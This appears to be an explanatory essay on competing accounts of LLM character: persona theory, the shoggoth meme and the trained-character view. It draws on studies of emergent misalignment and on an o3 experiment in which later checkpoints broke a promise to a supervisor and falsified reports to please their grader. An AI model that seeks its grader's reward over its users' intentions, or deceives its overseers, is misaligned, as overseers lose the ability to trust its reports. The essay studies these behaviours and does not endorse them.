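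The persona experiments fit the theory well, since the feature that controlled the misbehaviour also responded to unpleasant characters in ordinary text. The theory also explains why the purpose of the insecure code mattered, and why training with stated reasons might generalise better than training on the right actions alone, since reasons give more information about a character.

The strict version fits the quick repair less well. If each good answer counted as much as each bad one, a model would need about 6,000 good answers to cancel 6,000 bad ones, but GPT-4o needed no more than 140. One likely explanation is that training changes a model less once it predicts the examples well, so most of the 6,000 bad answers may have added little. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version too strong.

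Some of Dubiński and colleagues' results are harder to explain by character. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the standing instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", so that the instruction would account for the bad code. According to the theory, this technique, called inoculation prompting, should protect the Assistant's character, and it did prevent misalignment in ordinary conversations. But misaligned answers returned when the standing instruction was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which should select an honest character if it selects any. The model seems to have responded to the form of the instruction as well as its meaning.

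The evidence for pre-existing characters also has a built-in bias. OpenAI's autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text, so it was best suited to finding things the model had learned from such text. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in this kind of research in general. They cite evidence that chatbots have some features their pretrained versions lack, though these made up less than 1% of the features in one study.

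### The shoggoth

A popular cartoon gives a more sinister account. The Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted it in December 2022, according to a New York Times article quoted in ADS-L's *Meme in AI*. It showed two shoggoths, shapeless tentacled monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. One was labelled "GPT-3", and the other, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", was the same kind of creature with a smiley-face mask on one tentacle. In a February 2023 version, described in Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, the monster stands for pretraining and the smiley face for RLHF.

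Marks and colleagues spell out the view people often take from the cartoon. On this view, the model has its own goals, which may be incomprehensible to humans, and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those goals. It could stop playing the Assistant in a sufficiently unusual situation. If so, studying the Assistant's character will not be enough to predict what the model does, and serious misbehaviour might not resemble anything a human or a fictional character would do.

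When OpenAI's researchers made GPT-4o misbehave, it took on the personas of a stock villain and several satirists. These are human characters found in many novels and forum posts, so the model seemed to have other human personas behind its usual pleasant one. Marks and colleagues add that when chatbots continue text outside a conversation, they usually do so much as pretrained models do, with no sign of a hidden goal.

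Neither observation rules out a shoggoth, because a creature that can play a helpful assistant could also play a villain. But the shoggoth view then fits almost any behaviour, so the persona results don't support it. The part of the cartoon that has held up best is the idea that a model can have a pleasant manner after RLHF and still retain much of what it learned earlier, which can be true without there being a monster underneath.

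### The trained character as the real one

On a third account, the character that training produces is the model's real disposition in every sense that matters. This account rests mainly on the argument in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that RLHF leaves no separate core underneath. If so, a model that is reliably kind over a wide range of conditions is disposed to be kind. The villains it could also imitate are not its real self, just as the murderers in a novel are not the novelist's real self.

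This view predicts that the trained character will show up well beyond the conversations used in training. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that supports it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability question and a request for help with a mass poisoning. The model had to continue the user's message, not answer it. It made the coin favour the harmless question 88% of the time and the poisoning 1%. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

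In a post on the forum LessWrong, Clément Dumas connects this experiment with an idea from an illustration by @vgel, that the simulator powers the Assistant but the Assistant also has some power over the simulator. Marks and colleagues offer other readings, including that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes. Under any of these readings, training changed more than how the Assistant responds.

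The persona results are compatible with this view but limit it. GPT-4o needs to be able to represent a villain to understand fiction, so that ability does not count against its good character. But the models that behaved well on road trips and badly on fishing trips had no single character across all conditions. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the models that praised Black people and disparaged speakers of African American English. One can still describe such a model's disposition, but only by including the conditions, which a developer may not know.

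### Why the speed of change settles little

Fine-tuning can quickly cause emergent misalignment and quickly reverse it, which mostly shows that it can easily move a model between ways of behaving that the model already represents. People often cite emergent misalignment as proof that chatbots' good behaviour is only a mask, because a few thousand lines of bad code can make a helpful assistant malicious. But 140 examples of good code can undo the change, which by the same reasoning makes the malice superficial too, so the two results together count equally for and against masking.

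A difference between the two directions would be more informative. Ji and colleagues reported that models tend to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour, which is evidence of such a difference. However, a pretrained model produces whatever character fits the text, so it is not a villain by default.

OpenAI also gave the bad-advice training to a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. If safety training had been holding back a malicious character, this version should have been broadly malicious from the start. Before the bad-advice training, it gave misaligned answers to 7% of the questions, but these came from a few narrow areas, such as replies to vulnerable users. The bad advice made it about as misaligned as it had made the safety-trained version, so the narrow training did more than remove safety training. However, this version had still learned to be helpful, which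 may have suppressed other characters.

### A tendency that grew during training

All these accounts have to allow for the possibility that training gives a model new tendencies. The best recent evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which studied four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The study tested whether the model had learned to do what its users and developers intended or whatever it believed its grader, the program that scores its answers, would reward.

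The two usually coincide, so the researchers made them conflict. They trained copies of each version on invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often copies of the earliest and latest versions broke the promise.

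| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report, and in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 kinds of task, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, which makes it unlikely that they had merely learned the documents better.

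The result comes from a single training run, and the method is imperfect. When the researchers checked it on models they had trained to please a known party, it identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four tests it showed a model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model. The early version of o3 also sided with the grader to some extent, so the experiment shows an existing tendency growing. One could still describe the result as the selection of a character, perhaps a student who cares only about the exam, but the later training clearly changed more than the model's outward manner.

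RLHF against toxicity makes an existing behaviour rarer by favouring answers that judges like, and a model can avoid insults without working out who is judging it. In training of the kind o3 had, by contrast, working out what the grader checks can increase a model's reward across thousands of different tasks, so the training can reinforce it as a general strategy. The o3 results therefore do not show that RLHF has made polite models secretly attentive to their graders.

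They do point to a form of masking that ordinary toxicity tests would miss, in which a model avoids abusive language only because it expects a grader to penalise it. Højmark and colleagues did not test abusive language, but their method could be adapted to do so. Researchers would teach one copy of a chatbot that graders penalise abuse but its developers do not mind it, teach another copy the reverse, and compare how often each became abusive.
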